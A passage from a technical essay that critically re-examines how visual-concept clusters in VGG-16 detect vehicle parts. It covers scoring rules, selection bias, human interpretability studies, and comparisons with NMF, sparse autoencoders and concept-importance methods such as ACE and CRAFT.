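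The best visual concept has a higher AP than the best single filter on 93 of the 100 parts and the same AP on one. On five of the other six, its AP is lower by 0.06 or less. The sixth is an aeroplane part on which the filter has an AP of 0.42 and the concept 0.21. The tables identify parts only by number, but this one could plausibly be the nose, because the keypoint results show the same pattern there. Merging may be partly responsible, since it lowered the AP for the nose keypoint from 0.31 to 0.21.

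Wheel points raise the mean AP for cars considerably. *Semantic Part Detection via Matching* (2018), a later study on the same data, reports that nine of the 39 car parts are points on a wheel, one at the centre and eight around the rim. It uses only the centre because the annotators marked the other eight less consistently. In the table of car parts, nine have an AP between 0.92 and 0.97 and no other exceeds 0.60, so these nine are almost certainly the wheel points. The scoring rule hardly distinguishes them, because a car wheel fits into a 100-pixel patch. The rim is therefore at most about 50 pixels from the centre, so a single detection at the centre is within 56 pixels of all nine points.

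If the nine points count as one part, the mean for cars falls from 0.53 to 0.41 for visual concepts and from 0.36 to 0.23 for filters. The visual concepts' lead over filters doesn't shrink, but the typical car part is much harder to detect than the published mean suggests.

On 22 of the 100 semantic parts, the best visual concept has an AP below 0.30, and on three aeroplane parts its AP is 0.11 or lower, which is close to chance. These results are less favourable than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that every part has a visual concept that detects it reasonably well. Single filters do worse, with an AP below 0.30 on 49 parts.

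### What the support vector machines learned from

A support vector machine learns from labelled examples to separate one category from another with as wide a margin as possible. A linear one multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results.

Visual concepts and single filters also score positions with a weighted sum. Because the feature vectors f have length one, sorting positions by their distance from a centre c is the same as sorting them by f·c, which weights the 512 numbers by the coordinates of c. A single filter puts all the weight on one number. Apart from the scaling to length one, which hardly affected the filters' scores, the three detectors differ only in how they get their weights.

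A support vector machine can learn negative weights, so activity in a filter that responds strongly to headlights can count as evidence against a wheel. The coordinates of a cluster centre are averages of pool-4 values, which are never negative. Activity in the headlight filter therefore lowers a wheel concept's score only indirectly, because scaling the activation vector to length one shrinks its other coordinates.

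Wang and colleagues used two kinds of support vector machine, and their scores are not interchangeable. For the keypoint experiments, they trained one linear machine per vehicle class on pool-4 feature vectors from the marked keypoints, labelled by keypoint type, and from random patches, labelled as background. They intended it as an upper bound on what a method without part labels could achieve.

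The supervised detector reached a mean of 0.57 over the six classes, compared with 0.44 for unmerged concepts and 0.34 for the best single filters. Clustering closes a little under half the gap between the filters and the detector. It closes about three quarters of the gap for bicycles and motorbikes, but about a quarter for buses, trains and aeroplanes.

The machine is not a strict upper bound, however. On one motorbike keypoint, the centre of the head, the best unmerged concept scores 0.40 and the machine 0.37, although the machine could have used the same weights. One possible reason is that the machine was trained to classify patches, whereas the test involves ranking every position on the object.

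The other support vector machine appears in *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects*. The group first re-encoded each feature vector by locality-constrained linear coding, which approximates a vector as a weighted combination of nearby reference vectors. They used 45 reference vectors, so the machine received 45 numbers per position instead of 512. They then trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each part, with the marked positions as positive examples and positions far from the part as negative ones.

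This encoding probably loses information, so a machine trained with labels on the full vectors might score higher. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* reprints the scores and describes the machine as the one from the keypoint experiments, although the inputs differ.

Labeling parts also takes less manual work now than it did then. *Explainable Part-Based Vehicle Classifier with Spatial Awareness* (2026) needed a detector for 16 vehicle parts. Its developers marked ten pictures per part by hand, trained a model on them, corrected its output on further pictures and repeated the process, which saved 50% to 80% of the manual work. For someone who just wants to find wheels, this is now easier than searching through clusters.

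### How a stricter rule changes the verdict

The occlusion paper's tests required an IoU of at least 0.5, whether or not the object's size was known. The table shows the scores from these tests, and those of the paper's support vector machine, next to the scores under the 56-pixel rule, for which the size was always known.

| Class | Concept, 56 pixels, size known | Concept, IoU 0.5, size known | Concept, IoU 0.5, size unknown | Machine, IoU 0.5, size known | Machine, IoU 0.5, size unknown |
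|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Bicycles | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Motorbikes | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Buses | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Trains | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Aeroplanes | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

When the size is known, the best single concept has a mean average precision (mAP) of 30.6%, and the support vector machine has 40.4%. When the size is unknown, the scores are 15.8% and 25.9%. Under the 56-pixel rule, the mAP for visual concepts is 55%. The sets of parts may not be identical, since the 56-pixel scores cover only 100 of them, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

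Under the stricter rule, the centre of the detection must fall within an area of about 2,500 square pixels, a quarter of the area of the 56-pixel circle. A random detection would satisfy this rule about 3% of the time.

The coarse grid lowers the IoU only to 0.73 at worst, since the nearest grid position is at most 8 pixels from the marked centre in each direction. A bigger problem is probably that many visual concepts fire reliably at some distance from the centre of the part. For example, a concept for the top of a wheel may always fire 40 pixels too high, which is a hit under the 56-pixel rule but a miss under the IoU rule. Such a regular offset can be learned, and the group's later voting method made use of this.

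The support vector machine scores about 0.10 higher than the best concept whether or not the size is known, so their order doesn't depend on the rule. No scores at IoU 0.5 have been published for single filters, so the finding that patterns across filters detect parts better than single filters is supported only by scores under the looser rule. A filter that responds to one small detail might locate a part more precisely than a visual concept does, which would shrink the concepts' lead under the stricter rule.

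Restricting the angle of view, by contrast, raises the scores. In 2015, Wang and colleagues divided the test pictures of cars into five groups, from front to rear, and reported each keypoint's score in the view where it was highest. The mean rose from 0.38 to 0.58 for single filters, from 0.45 to 0.67 for visual concepts, and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the support vector machine. They took this as a sign that the network represents the same part differently from different sides. But some of the rise must come from having a larger share of correct candidates. For example, nearly every picture from behind shows the rear lights, so their AP goes up in that view even if the detector is no better.

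### Picking the best of 200

The score for a part is the AP of the best of roughly 200 visual concepts, and the group appears to have chosen that concept by its AP on the test images. With so many candidates, its score is likely to be partly due to luck.

As a rough estimate, suppose that a part appears 100 times in the test pictures and that 200 concepts each have a true AP of 0.5. If AP behaves like a simple proportion, its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed, the highest measured AP among the 200 concepts would exceed the true value by 2.75 standard errors on average, or about 0.14. For a part that appears 400 times, the excess would be about 0.07.

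The actual inflation must be smaller, since most of the 200 concepts respond to something else and have no chance of scoring highest for a given part. If five concepts do have a chance, the expected excess is 1.16 standard errors, which is 0.06 with 100 examples and 0.03 with 400, so the inflation is largest for rare parts.

Picking the best candidate also inflates the score for single filters, and there are more of them to pick from, with 512 filters at pool-4 compared with 176 to 257 merged concepts. If all candidates were equally good, the best filter's score would exceed its true value by 3.04 standard errors, slightly more than the best concept's would. The best filter still scores lower than the best concept on 93 out of 100 parts.

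One weakness of this defence is that extra candidates raise the best score by chance only if they score close to the best. If five visual concepts but only one filter respond to a part, selection favours the visual concepts by about 0.06 with 100 examples. Visual concepts lead filters by an average of 0.12 across the six classes and 0.17 for cars, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the average lead, though it could explain a narrow lead on an individual part.

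The comparison with the support vector machine is less reliable. Visual concepts are selected from hundreds of candidates using the test pictures, while the support vector machine learns its weights from the training pictures alone. Its advantage over visual concepts is therefore probably larger than the published 0.13.

Labels already exist for choosing visual concepts and filters on one set of pictures and scoring them on another. According to *Semantic Part Detection via Matching*, the group's data include 395 training and 409 test pictures for sedans. For each part, one would find the visual concept with the highest AP on the training pictures and report its AP on the test pictures, then do the same for single filters. Swapping the two sets and averaging the results would reduce the dependence on the split. The difference between these scores and the published ones would measure the inflation.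 Wang and colleagues do select the supporting concepts on training pictures in their voting method.

The group also chose the number of clusters by looking at scores, in this case on car keypoints. This choice matters less, because even the lowest-scoring setting, 64 clusters, had a higher mean score than the best filters.

### An untrained network and random centres

Choosing on separate pictures would remove the luck, but it would not show how much of a good score comes from training and how much from the network's architecture. The group's comparisons can't show this either, because all the detectors used the same trained network. One could test it by giving VGG-16 random weights, then repeating the clustering and scoring. A car wheel is a dark ring on a lighter body, always at about the same size, and even random filters respond to contrast, so some clusters from an untrained network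 would probably detect wheels better than chance. Only the amount by which the trained network's clusters outscore those clusters is evidence that training on object names produced a representation of wheels.

To test whether the clustering itself matters, one can skip K-means and use 200 feature vectors drawn at random from the pool as centres. Each centre is then the template of a single patch. If the best of these templates detects parts nearly as well as the best visual concept, the feature vectors distinguish parts, but there is no evidence that they form natural groups. A random draw would almost certainly include frequent parts such as wheels, so the comparison is most informative for rare parts.

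Another baseline is a detector that ignores the picture and always points to the part's most common position. It could score well with a tolerance of 56 pixels, particularly within one angle of view. In tightly cropped side views of cars, for example, the wheels are always near the two lower corners. A visual concept should clearly outperform this baseline before anyone concludes that it recognises the part.

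### A checklist for part-detector claims

For any claim that a cluster detects a part, it helps to check the following:

- **Selection:** Did the testers choose the cluster on different pictures from those they scored it on? How many candidates did they choose from?
- **Tolerance:** How close to the marked part must a detection be, and what would random detections score under the same rule?
- **Wrong answers:** Do the test pictures contain parts that look similar, as well as scenery without the object?
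- **Size:** Did the detector know the size and position of the object beforehand?
- **Rivals:** Did single filters get the same pictures, scoring rule and freedom to pick the best? What exactly did the supervised detector learn from?
- **Controls:** How do an untrained network, random centres and a rule based only on position score?
- **Individual parts:** Are there scores for each part, and do near-duplicates such as nine points on one wheel raise the mean?

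## Finding out what each visual concept responds to

The detection scores describe only the concept that best detects each part. Wang and colleagues point out that for cars, these concepts make up about a fifth of the roughly 200. The scores also don't show what a good detector responds to. A concept that detects wheels might respond to wheels as parts of a car, or to dark rings of a certain size, which on a car are nearly always wheels.

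If the clusters correspond to object parts, patches showing a headlight from the front and from the side should fall into the same cluster, even though they look different. If the clusters correspond to local appearance, patches that look alike should share a cluster even when they show different parts.

### Judging clusters by eye

The simplest check is to look at the patches. For each concept, Wang and colleagues displayed the six patches closest to the cluster centre next to six drawn at random from the closest 500. The closest six show the best matches, and the random six give some idea of how quickly the resemblance fades. They did the same for single filters, ranking patches by how strongly the filter responded. The patches in both sets often looked very similar for concepts, but less so for filters. They estimated that about 70% of the concepts at pool-4 are visually coherent, compared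 with about 30% of the filters.

They give no criterion for coherence and appear to have done the judging themselves, knowing which method each patch came from. The two percentages also refer to different totals. If the first refers to the 176 merged car concepts, it amounts to about 123 concepts, while 30% of 512 filters is about 154. The layer may therefore contain as many coherent filters as coherent concepts, though several of those filters may respond to the same thing.

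Some of the difference also follows from how the method picks the patches. Patches near the same cluster centre are similar overall across all 512 filters, while patches that strongly activate one filter need only share a high value on that filter. The patches nearest to almost any feature vector would therefore probably look more alike than a filter's top patches, so random centres would be a useful control here too.

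Wang and colleagues also averaged the 500 closest patches pixel by pixel, and did the same with their edge maps. Contours that lie in the same place in most patches stay sharp in the average, and the rest blur. The averages for concepts were sharper than those for filters. However, a sharp average is evidence that the patches look alike, not that they show the same part. Wheels with many different hubcaps give a blurred centre, while painted panels above a strip of road could give a clear picture even if half were doors and half were bumpers.

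At pool-5, showing patches that fill the receptive field makes visual concepts look less coherent than they are. Wang and colleagues showed this by using a deconvolution network, which projects a response back onto the image, to find the pixels that mattered most. These pixels covered a much smaller region than the patch, and the patches looked more alike within that region. If the region were half as wide as the patch, three quarters of the patch would have little effect on the feature vector. Patches 212 pixels wide can also make a concept look more coherent than it is, because nearly all of them show most of a car.

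### How well people can tell what a unit responds to

Recent studies replace such judgements with a prediction task. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 single units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. When the new images were the most extreme available, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than one almost a decade old.

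For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the strongly activating image came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th. Units that people understood well with the most extreme images were not reliably easy to understand with less extreme ones. Someone who can describe a unit's top images therefore has only weak evidence of how it behaves on other images.

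This limits what we can learn from the random sample of six patches. If each of the 176 clusters contains at least 400 patches, the pool has more than 70,000 feature vectors, and the closest 500 are less than 1% of it. Even the random six therefore probably come from the range in which people do well, though the comparison is rough because the percentiles in the human study refer to whole images. Average precision also depends on much weaker matches, so a concept can look coherent in its best 500 patches and still detect its part poorly.

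Weaker matches can reveal things that the strongest ones don't. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a case in which images with mid-range activations revealed a known bias in a network, but the images with the highest activations did not. The equivalent for a visual concept is to inspect patches near the firing threshold.

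*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports the human study closest to the comparison between concepts and filters. People took the two-image test on single units and on patterns across many units, in VGG-16 and one other network. The patterns were found by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few patterns without negative values. On VGG-16, people chose correctly in 81.5% of trials for patterns and 77.1% for single units. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise what the images had in common, they recognised it in 63% and 54% of trials.

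The advantage is real but much smaller than the 70% against 30% that Wang and colleagues estimated by eye. The two results are not directly comparable, since Colin and colleagues tested units from eleven layers on pictures of all kinds. Accuracy for the patterns rose with layer depth, so the gap at pool-4, a fairly deep layer, may be wider than the average across layers.

Colin and colleagues also found that people can pass this test without recognising the pattern. If the weakly activating images all show monkeys, people can answer correctly by rejecting the new image with a monkey in it. The researchers therefore ran a version with ResNet-50, their other network, in which the weakly activating images came from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. The gap between patterns and single units widened from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, although they consider the control only partly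 successful. Visual concepts would suit this kind of test because all the patches come from one class of object, so people couldn't use the category to find the answer.

High scores can have other causes too. In a pilot for *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), 42 people judged which of two partly covered copies of an image would activate a unit more. Even the control group was right in 83% of trials, so a score of 80% means little without a control group that did the same task.

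People also find it easier to name a pattern than to predict where it occurs. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) ran a small study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showing 16 people two features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned patterns. Most correctly named the features as branches and water. They then predicted how strongly each region of further images would activate the feature, and their predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the true values. A label such as "wheel" under a row of patches is likewise a hypothesis about where the concept will respond, which one can test on new pictures.

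### One concept for several parts, several concepts for one part

To learn what the remaining concepts do, Wang and colleagues found the part that each concept detects best. Many had a low AP even for that part. One reason is that the scoring penalises a concept that responds to two similar parts. Suppose side windows and windscreens are equally common, and a concept responds equally to both and to nothing else. Its AP is about 0.5 for either part alone but 1.0 for the two together.

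They therefore also scored each concept on its best set of two, three or four parts, with a penalty if it missed any of them. The APs rose considerably, and most concepts responded to one, two or three parts.

Some of this rise would occur even for a poor detector. The 39 car parts form 92,131 possible sets of two to four, so the best set is more likely to score well by luck than the best single part. Random detections also score better, since their hit rate under the 56-pixel rule rises from about 13% for one part to about 52% for four well-separated parts. Nine of the car labels are points on a wheel, so a concept that responds only to wheels could count as detecting four parts. Choosing the set on different pictures from those used to score it would remove the effect of luck, but not the other two.

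The individual examples are more informative than the overall rise. One car concept responds to two parts that the annotators described as "side body and ground" and "front bumper and ground". These parts have no everyday name in common, but both show painted metal above a strip of road. Wang and colleagues also mention the centre of a bicycle wheel and the chain ring as different parts that look alike. We would expect such combinations if the clusters track local appearance. Another car concept responds to both side windows and front windows, but it could be tracking windows as a kind of part.

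Many parts also have several concepts. According to Wang and colleagues, these usually correspond to different, partly overlapping regions of the part, such as the upper edge of a wheel, and combining them improves detection. The method probably produces these multiple concepts because a 100-pixel window moving across a wheel in steps of 16 pixels captures a series of different views, and K-means clusters these views without regard to where people would say a part begins or ends.

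### Background and unexplained concepts

Some concepts, especially for aeroplanes and trains, have a low AP even for their best set of parts. Many of them respond to the background. Wang and colleagues show one that responds to the sky around aeroplanes and others that respond to railway tracks and trees near trains. K-means treats background and object alike, so finding a cluster is no evidence that it represents a part of the object.

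Whether a concept counts as background depends partly on the labels. Wang and colleagues list railway coaches among the background for trains, although a coach is part of the train. Several labelled parts also include some surroundings, such as the ground under a bumper. A concept for such a part may respond less reliably when the car is on grass instead of tarmac.

A few concepts have no obvious interpretation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to limitations of the clustering and of the network's features. Repeating the clustering from different starting centres helps to tell these causes apart. If the same odd mixture of patches forms each time, the network probably represents them as similar for a reason that people can't see.

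The number of concepts in this group depends on who judges them. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students without special knowledge of the field rated whether features were interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), to reduce bias from the researchers' own ratings. The same procedure would give a more reliable figure for visual concepts than 70%, but it would still measure whether people see a common pattern, not whether they can predict where the concept fires.

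### The same part from different sides

Wang and colleagues noticed that many clusters contain a part seen from only one side, so they ran the test that scores each car keypoint in its best angle of view. Scoring keypoints this way raised the mean AP of all three kinds of detector by about 0.2. The table shows where visual concepts and the support vector machine gained.

| Keypoint | Concept, all views | Concept, best view | Machine, all views | Machine, best view |
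|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Windscreen | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Rear window | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Headlight | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Rear light | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Front | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Side | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Headlights show most clearly that concepts depend on the view. Restricting the view raises the concept's AP by 0.32 but the machine's by only 0.12. The machine learned from headlights labelled in all views, so it could give weight to whatever they have in common, while a cluster centre averages patches that already look alike. But the machine also had less room to improve. For rear windows and rear lights, it gained more than the concepts did, though scores for these parts rise partly because they are more common in views from behind.

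The test also allows a different concept to score best in each view, so it doesn't measure how well a single concept detects a part across views. To measure that, one could take the concept that best detects headlights from the front, score it on headlights seen from the side, and compare it with the concept that scores best there. If the first concept did much worse, the clustering would be splitting one part into several clusters by appearance.

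### Covering the object with about one concept per position

Wang and colleagues claim that visual concepts describe nearly the whole object, whereas keypoints mark only a few places on it. They illustrate this with computer-generated cars, using boxes to mark the best-matching concept at each of many locations. The boxes cover most of the car, but this is weak evidence because every feature vector has a nearest cluster centre, even if that centre is far away. Coverage is meaningful only if a feature vector must lie within some set distance of a centre to count as a match.

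Wang and colleagues later varied this limit and counted how many concepts fire at each position. Most positions activate no concept when the limit is below a distance of about 0.7, about one when it is around 0.7, and three or more when it is well above 0.7. The results were almost identical for all six vehicle classes.

An average of one concept per position is unremarkable by itself, because the average must pass through one at some point as the threshold rises. If concepts fired independently of each other and equally often everywhere, that average would leave 37% of positions with none. A much lower percentage would mean that different concepts cover different parts of the object.

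The observation suggests a compact code that gives each position a 1 for every concept within 0.7 of its feature vector and a 0 for every other concept. If one of 200 concepts is active, identifying it takes less than 8 bits, while the original feature vector has 512 numbers. Wang and colleagues relate this code to Barlow's idea of sparse coding. They expect it to make models of objects easier to learn, because a model that generates a few ones and zeros is simpler than one that generates 512 continuous values.

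However, the code discards a lot of information. For a centre of length one, a distance of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, so two vectors on opposite sides of the same centre can be up to 82 degrees apart. Vectors without negative values are never more than 90 degrees apart, so two patches with the same code can in principle have almost nothing in common. How often this happens depends on how tightly the vectors cluster around the centres.

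### Parts or local appearance

The part labels cannot show whether a cluster responds to an object part or to a particular appearance, because the annotators defined each part as one visual pattern. A detector of that pattern and a detector of the part therefore receive the same score.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They used K-means to find patterns across the units of a ResNet-50, and replaced the human participants of the two-image test with a program that chooses the new image most similar to a unit's top images. They ran the program with similarity measured by average colour, by perceptual structure and by category label. K-means patterns were more predictable than single units on all three measures, but the gain was largest for colour, smaller for perceptual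 structure and smallest for category labels. In this network, then, clustering grouped images more by how they look than by what kind of thing they show.

Klindt and colleagues also found that K-means clusters looked more coherent than single units even in untrained networks. The difference between 70% and 30% is therefore weaker evidence that training produced representations of parts.

Both findings apply only loosely to pool-4. Klindt and colleagues studied an early layer, where one would expect colour to matter, and averaged the activations over each image instead of clustering individual positions. When they applied the method to recordings of human brain activity, the gain tended to be larger for colour in early visual areas and for category labels in some later ones. A network may show the same shift from early to late layers.

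A single visual concept detects car wheels with an AP of 0.94 across many makes and colours of car, so the network's activations are evidently similar even for patches whose pixels differ greatly. Together, the evidence suggests that visual concepts are clusters of local appearance, as measured by those activations. A cluster matches a part when the part looks much the same on every car and unlike anything else nearby, which is true of wheels but not of windows or bumpers.

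A stricter test would use different parts that look alike and views of the same part that look different. For a concept that detects the centre of a bicycle wheel, one could compare its distance to chain rings, which look similar, with its distance to wheel centres seen at a steep angle. If the chain rings are closer, the concept responds to appearance. Repeating the comparison at several layers would show whether deeper layers come closer to representing parts.

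## Choosing another decomposition or another network

K-means puts each feature vector in exactly one cluster, so some clusters that mix two kinds of thing may result from this rule rather than from the network. Other methods describe a vector as a sum of several patterns, and other networks produce different vectors.

### One problem with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat K-means and its main rivals as versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning. The feature vectors form the rows of a matrix A. A dictionary V holds a list of patterns, and a matrix of codes U records how much of each pattern each vector contains. The aim is to choose U and V so that their product is as close to A as possible, which means minimising

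‖A − UVᵀ‖²

Many pairs of U and V give the same product, so the patterns depend on the constraints one adds.

| Method | Constraint on the codes | Constraint on the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | exactly one entry per vector, equal to 1 | none |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | none | patterns at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | no negative values | no negative values |
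| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes them, with few non-zero entries | usually none |

For K-means, the patterns are the cluster centres, and the expression above is the same total squared distance as before. Matrix factorisation suits pool-4 because the layer's values are never negative. The method can only add patterns, so one pattern cannot cancel another. A sparse autoencoder computes the code by multiplying each vector by learned weights and setting most of the results to zero. It then multiplies the code by the dictionary to approximate the original vector. The dictionary usually has more patterns than the layer has filters.

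Suppose a layer has three filters, for curved edges, dark texture and smooth paint, and a patch showing a wheel on the road gives the vector (4, 5, 1). The dictionary contains vectors for a wheel (4, 2, 0), tarmac (0, 3, 0) and a door panel (0, 0, 4). The best code under each constraint is as follows.

| Method | Wheel | Tarmac | Door panel | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
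| K-means | 1 | 0 | 0 | (4, 2, 0) | 10 |
| Sparse autoencoder, at most two patterns | 1 | 1 | 0 | (4, 5, 0) | 1 |
| Matrix factorisation | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | (4, 5, 1) | 0 |

K-means leaves out the road, and the autoencoder leaves out only the trace of paint. In practice each method learns its own dictionary, which can change how it represents the patch. An autoencoder with room for a fourth pattern might learn "wheel on tarmac", (4, 5, 1), and reproduce the patch perfectly with that pattern alone. The wheel pattern would then stay at zero even though the patch shows a wheel, and it would miss many wheels when used as a detector.

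Visual concepts partly avoid the limits of K-means. K-means assigns each vector to one cluster, but the firing rule lets several concepts or none fire at a position. The one-cluster constraint therefore affects where the centres lie more than how one can use them.

### Reconstruction, stability and readability

Fel and colleagues compared three of these methods on the last hidden layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. They measured the reconstruction error relative to the activations, and how much the dictionary changed when they extracted it from different subsets of the pictures. The results for ResNet-50, one of the three, are typical.

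| Method | Relative error | Share of zeros in the codes | Change between subsets (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

K-means reconstructs worst but gives the most stable dictionary. Fel and colleagues prefer matrix factorisation as a compromise, partly because earlier human studies found its patterns easy to interpret. Their K-means codes were 95% zeros, which means they used only about 20 clusters per class. Yuille's group used around 200. The lowest possible error falls as the number of clusters rises, so K-means would probably reconstruct better in their setting.

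Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations much better than matrix factorisation does, but they are unstable. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained dictionaries of 2,000 patterns on the activations of DINOv2, the successor of DINO. An ordinary sparse autoencoder explained 90% of the variance, compared with 67% and 55% for two variants of matrix factorisation. The paper then repeated the training on the same data with a different random seed and paired the patterns from the two runs. The average cosine similarity within a pair was 0.54 for the autoencoder and 0.93 for both kinds of factorisation.

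They interpret a value of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the patterns recur in a new run and the rest are replaced by unrelated ones. But the average would be the same if every pattern rotated by 57 degrees between runs. In the first case, one can run the autoencoder several times and keep the patterns that recur, while in the second hardly any would recur.

Their remedy is to build every pattern from real activations:

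D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is a pattern. The newer method still uses K-means to summarise the data, and C contains the resulting 32,000 centres. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to one, and Λ is a correction whose size is kept small. Every pattern is therefore close to a weighted average of vectors that the network actually produces. This constraint raised the stability to 0.93 while the explained variance stayed at 89%.

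Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own pattern, whose strength showed whether the object was present. On DINOv2 features, K-means was right in 77% of cases, an ordinary autoencoder in 81% and the version built from real activations in 95%. The 77% is a poor result, because the sets contained 9 to 20 kinds of object and always answering "absent" would be right in 56% to 80% of cases. But the test also puts K-means at a disadvantage. It used one vector for the whole collage, and K-means assigns each vector to a single cluster, so it can detect only one of the four objects. A vector for a single position seldom has to represent several objects.

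A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee patterns that people can interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three networks and three image sets. To score interpretability, they gave a language model captions of image regions along with a pattern's activation in each. The model generated a description of what the pattern represents, then used it to predict the activations on other images. All the autoencoders explained at least 89% of the variance, but the average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The score depends on the captions as well as the patterns, so a low value may partly reflect vague captions. Other common quality measures, such as sparsity and the similarity between patterns, did not predict this score well either.

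Dictionary learning also divides broad concepts into narrower ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable, because the method assumes that each vector is a sum of a few separate patterns. A dictionary for vehicles, for instance, might split "wheel" into "car wheel" and "bicycle wheel", with no entry for what they share. Switching from K-means to an autoencoder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of one part having many concepts.

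### Single units or patterns across units

All these methods look for patterns across many filters. Zhou and colleagues had instead studied units one at a time, showing people the image regions that activated a unit most and asking what the regions had in common. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues automated this approach in *Network Dissection*. They compared the region where each unit is active with pixel-level labels for a long list of concepts, and counted the units that matched a concept. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues object that this method can find only concepts on the list, and that a match with a label does not guarantee that people can understand the unit.

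Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They rotated the axes of a layer at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and any linear classifier can be adjusted to work as well as before, but the rotated units matched far fewer concepts than the originals.

In the earlier example with two filters, neither filter alone could separate the wheel (0.8, 0.6) from both the headlight (0.9, 0.1) and the tarmac (0.1, 0.9). After a 45-degree rotation, the value on the first axis is 0.99 for the wheel and 0.71 for the other two, so a single unit now detects wheels. Rotations can therefore create detectors, although Bau and colleagues' result implies that a random rotation destroys many more than it creates.

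K-means finds the same clusters after a rotation if the starting centres are rotated with the data, because a rotation preserves every distance. We therefore can't tell from the success of visual concepts whether the network's own axes are special, or conclude from the rotation test that single units are the best detectors.

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi addressed the second question in *Net2Vec* (2018). They used labelled pictures to learn the best weighted combination of filters for each concept. They found that most concepts need several filters and that one filter often contributes to several concepts. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that clusters detect most vehicle parts better than single filters do, although they obtained the clusters' weights without part labels.

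Researchers now often explain such results by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units and so must share units among them. But there are also reasons to expect single units to be interpretable. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that if only a few of the underlying variables are active at a time and activations cannot be negative, the best code under its model aligns individual neurons with individual variables. VGG-16 sets each filter's negative outputs to zero, which makes the original axes different from rotated ones.

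The methods can also favour one side. *Letting the neural code speak* points out that studies of brain cells usually test hundreds to thousands of images and may miss the ones that a cell responds to most, which makes single cells look less interpretable than they are. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a stable autoencoder with 32,000 patterns on DINOv2 and found that the patterns were spread over many units, only slightly more concentrated than random directions. The method may have biased this result, because it requires each pattern to be a weighted average of real activations, which involve many units at once. A pattern confined to one unit would be almost impossible, even if that unit had a clear meaning.

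So the evidence supports a middle position. The network's axes carry more meaning than arbitrary directions, but most parts involve several of them.

### Whether the network uses what a concept detects

Hu and colleagues warned that a good part detector doesn't necessarily affect the network's decision. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn, where a "grass" concept may help describe the activations although the network doesn't need grass to recognise the dog. The activations at pool-4 have to carry information for all of VGG-16's classes, not only cars.

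Suppose the later layers compute the score for "car" by weighting the three filters in the earlier example by 2, −1 and 0. The patch (4, 5, 1) then scores 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. Matrix factorisation represented this patch as one wheel, one tarmac and a quarter of a door panel. Removing each pattern has the following effect on the score.

| Pattern removed | Remaining vector | Score for "car" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
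| Wheel | (0, 3, 1) | −3 | −6 |
| Tarmac | (4, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 1) | 6 | +3 |
| Door panel | (4, 5, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The code detects the door panel correctly, but the score ignores it. No amount of testing against part labels would reveal this.

Existing methods differ in how they measure such effects. Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE), which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts the pictures of a class into segments of several sizes and clusters the segments' activations with K-means, much as Yuille's group clusters the activations at individual positions. It then measures how the class score responds when the activations move a small step in the direction of each concept. In the example, the responses are 6 for the wheel, −3 for the tarmac and 0 for the door panel.

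CRAFT, a method that uses matrix factorisation, weakens all the concepts at random and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the score involves each one:

Sᵢ = E[Var(score | all concepts except i)] / Var(score)

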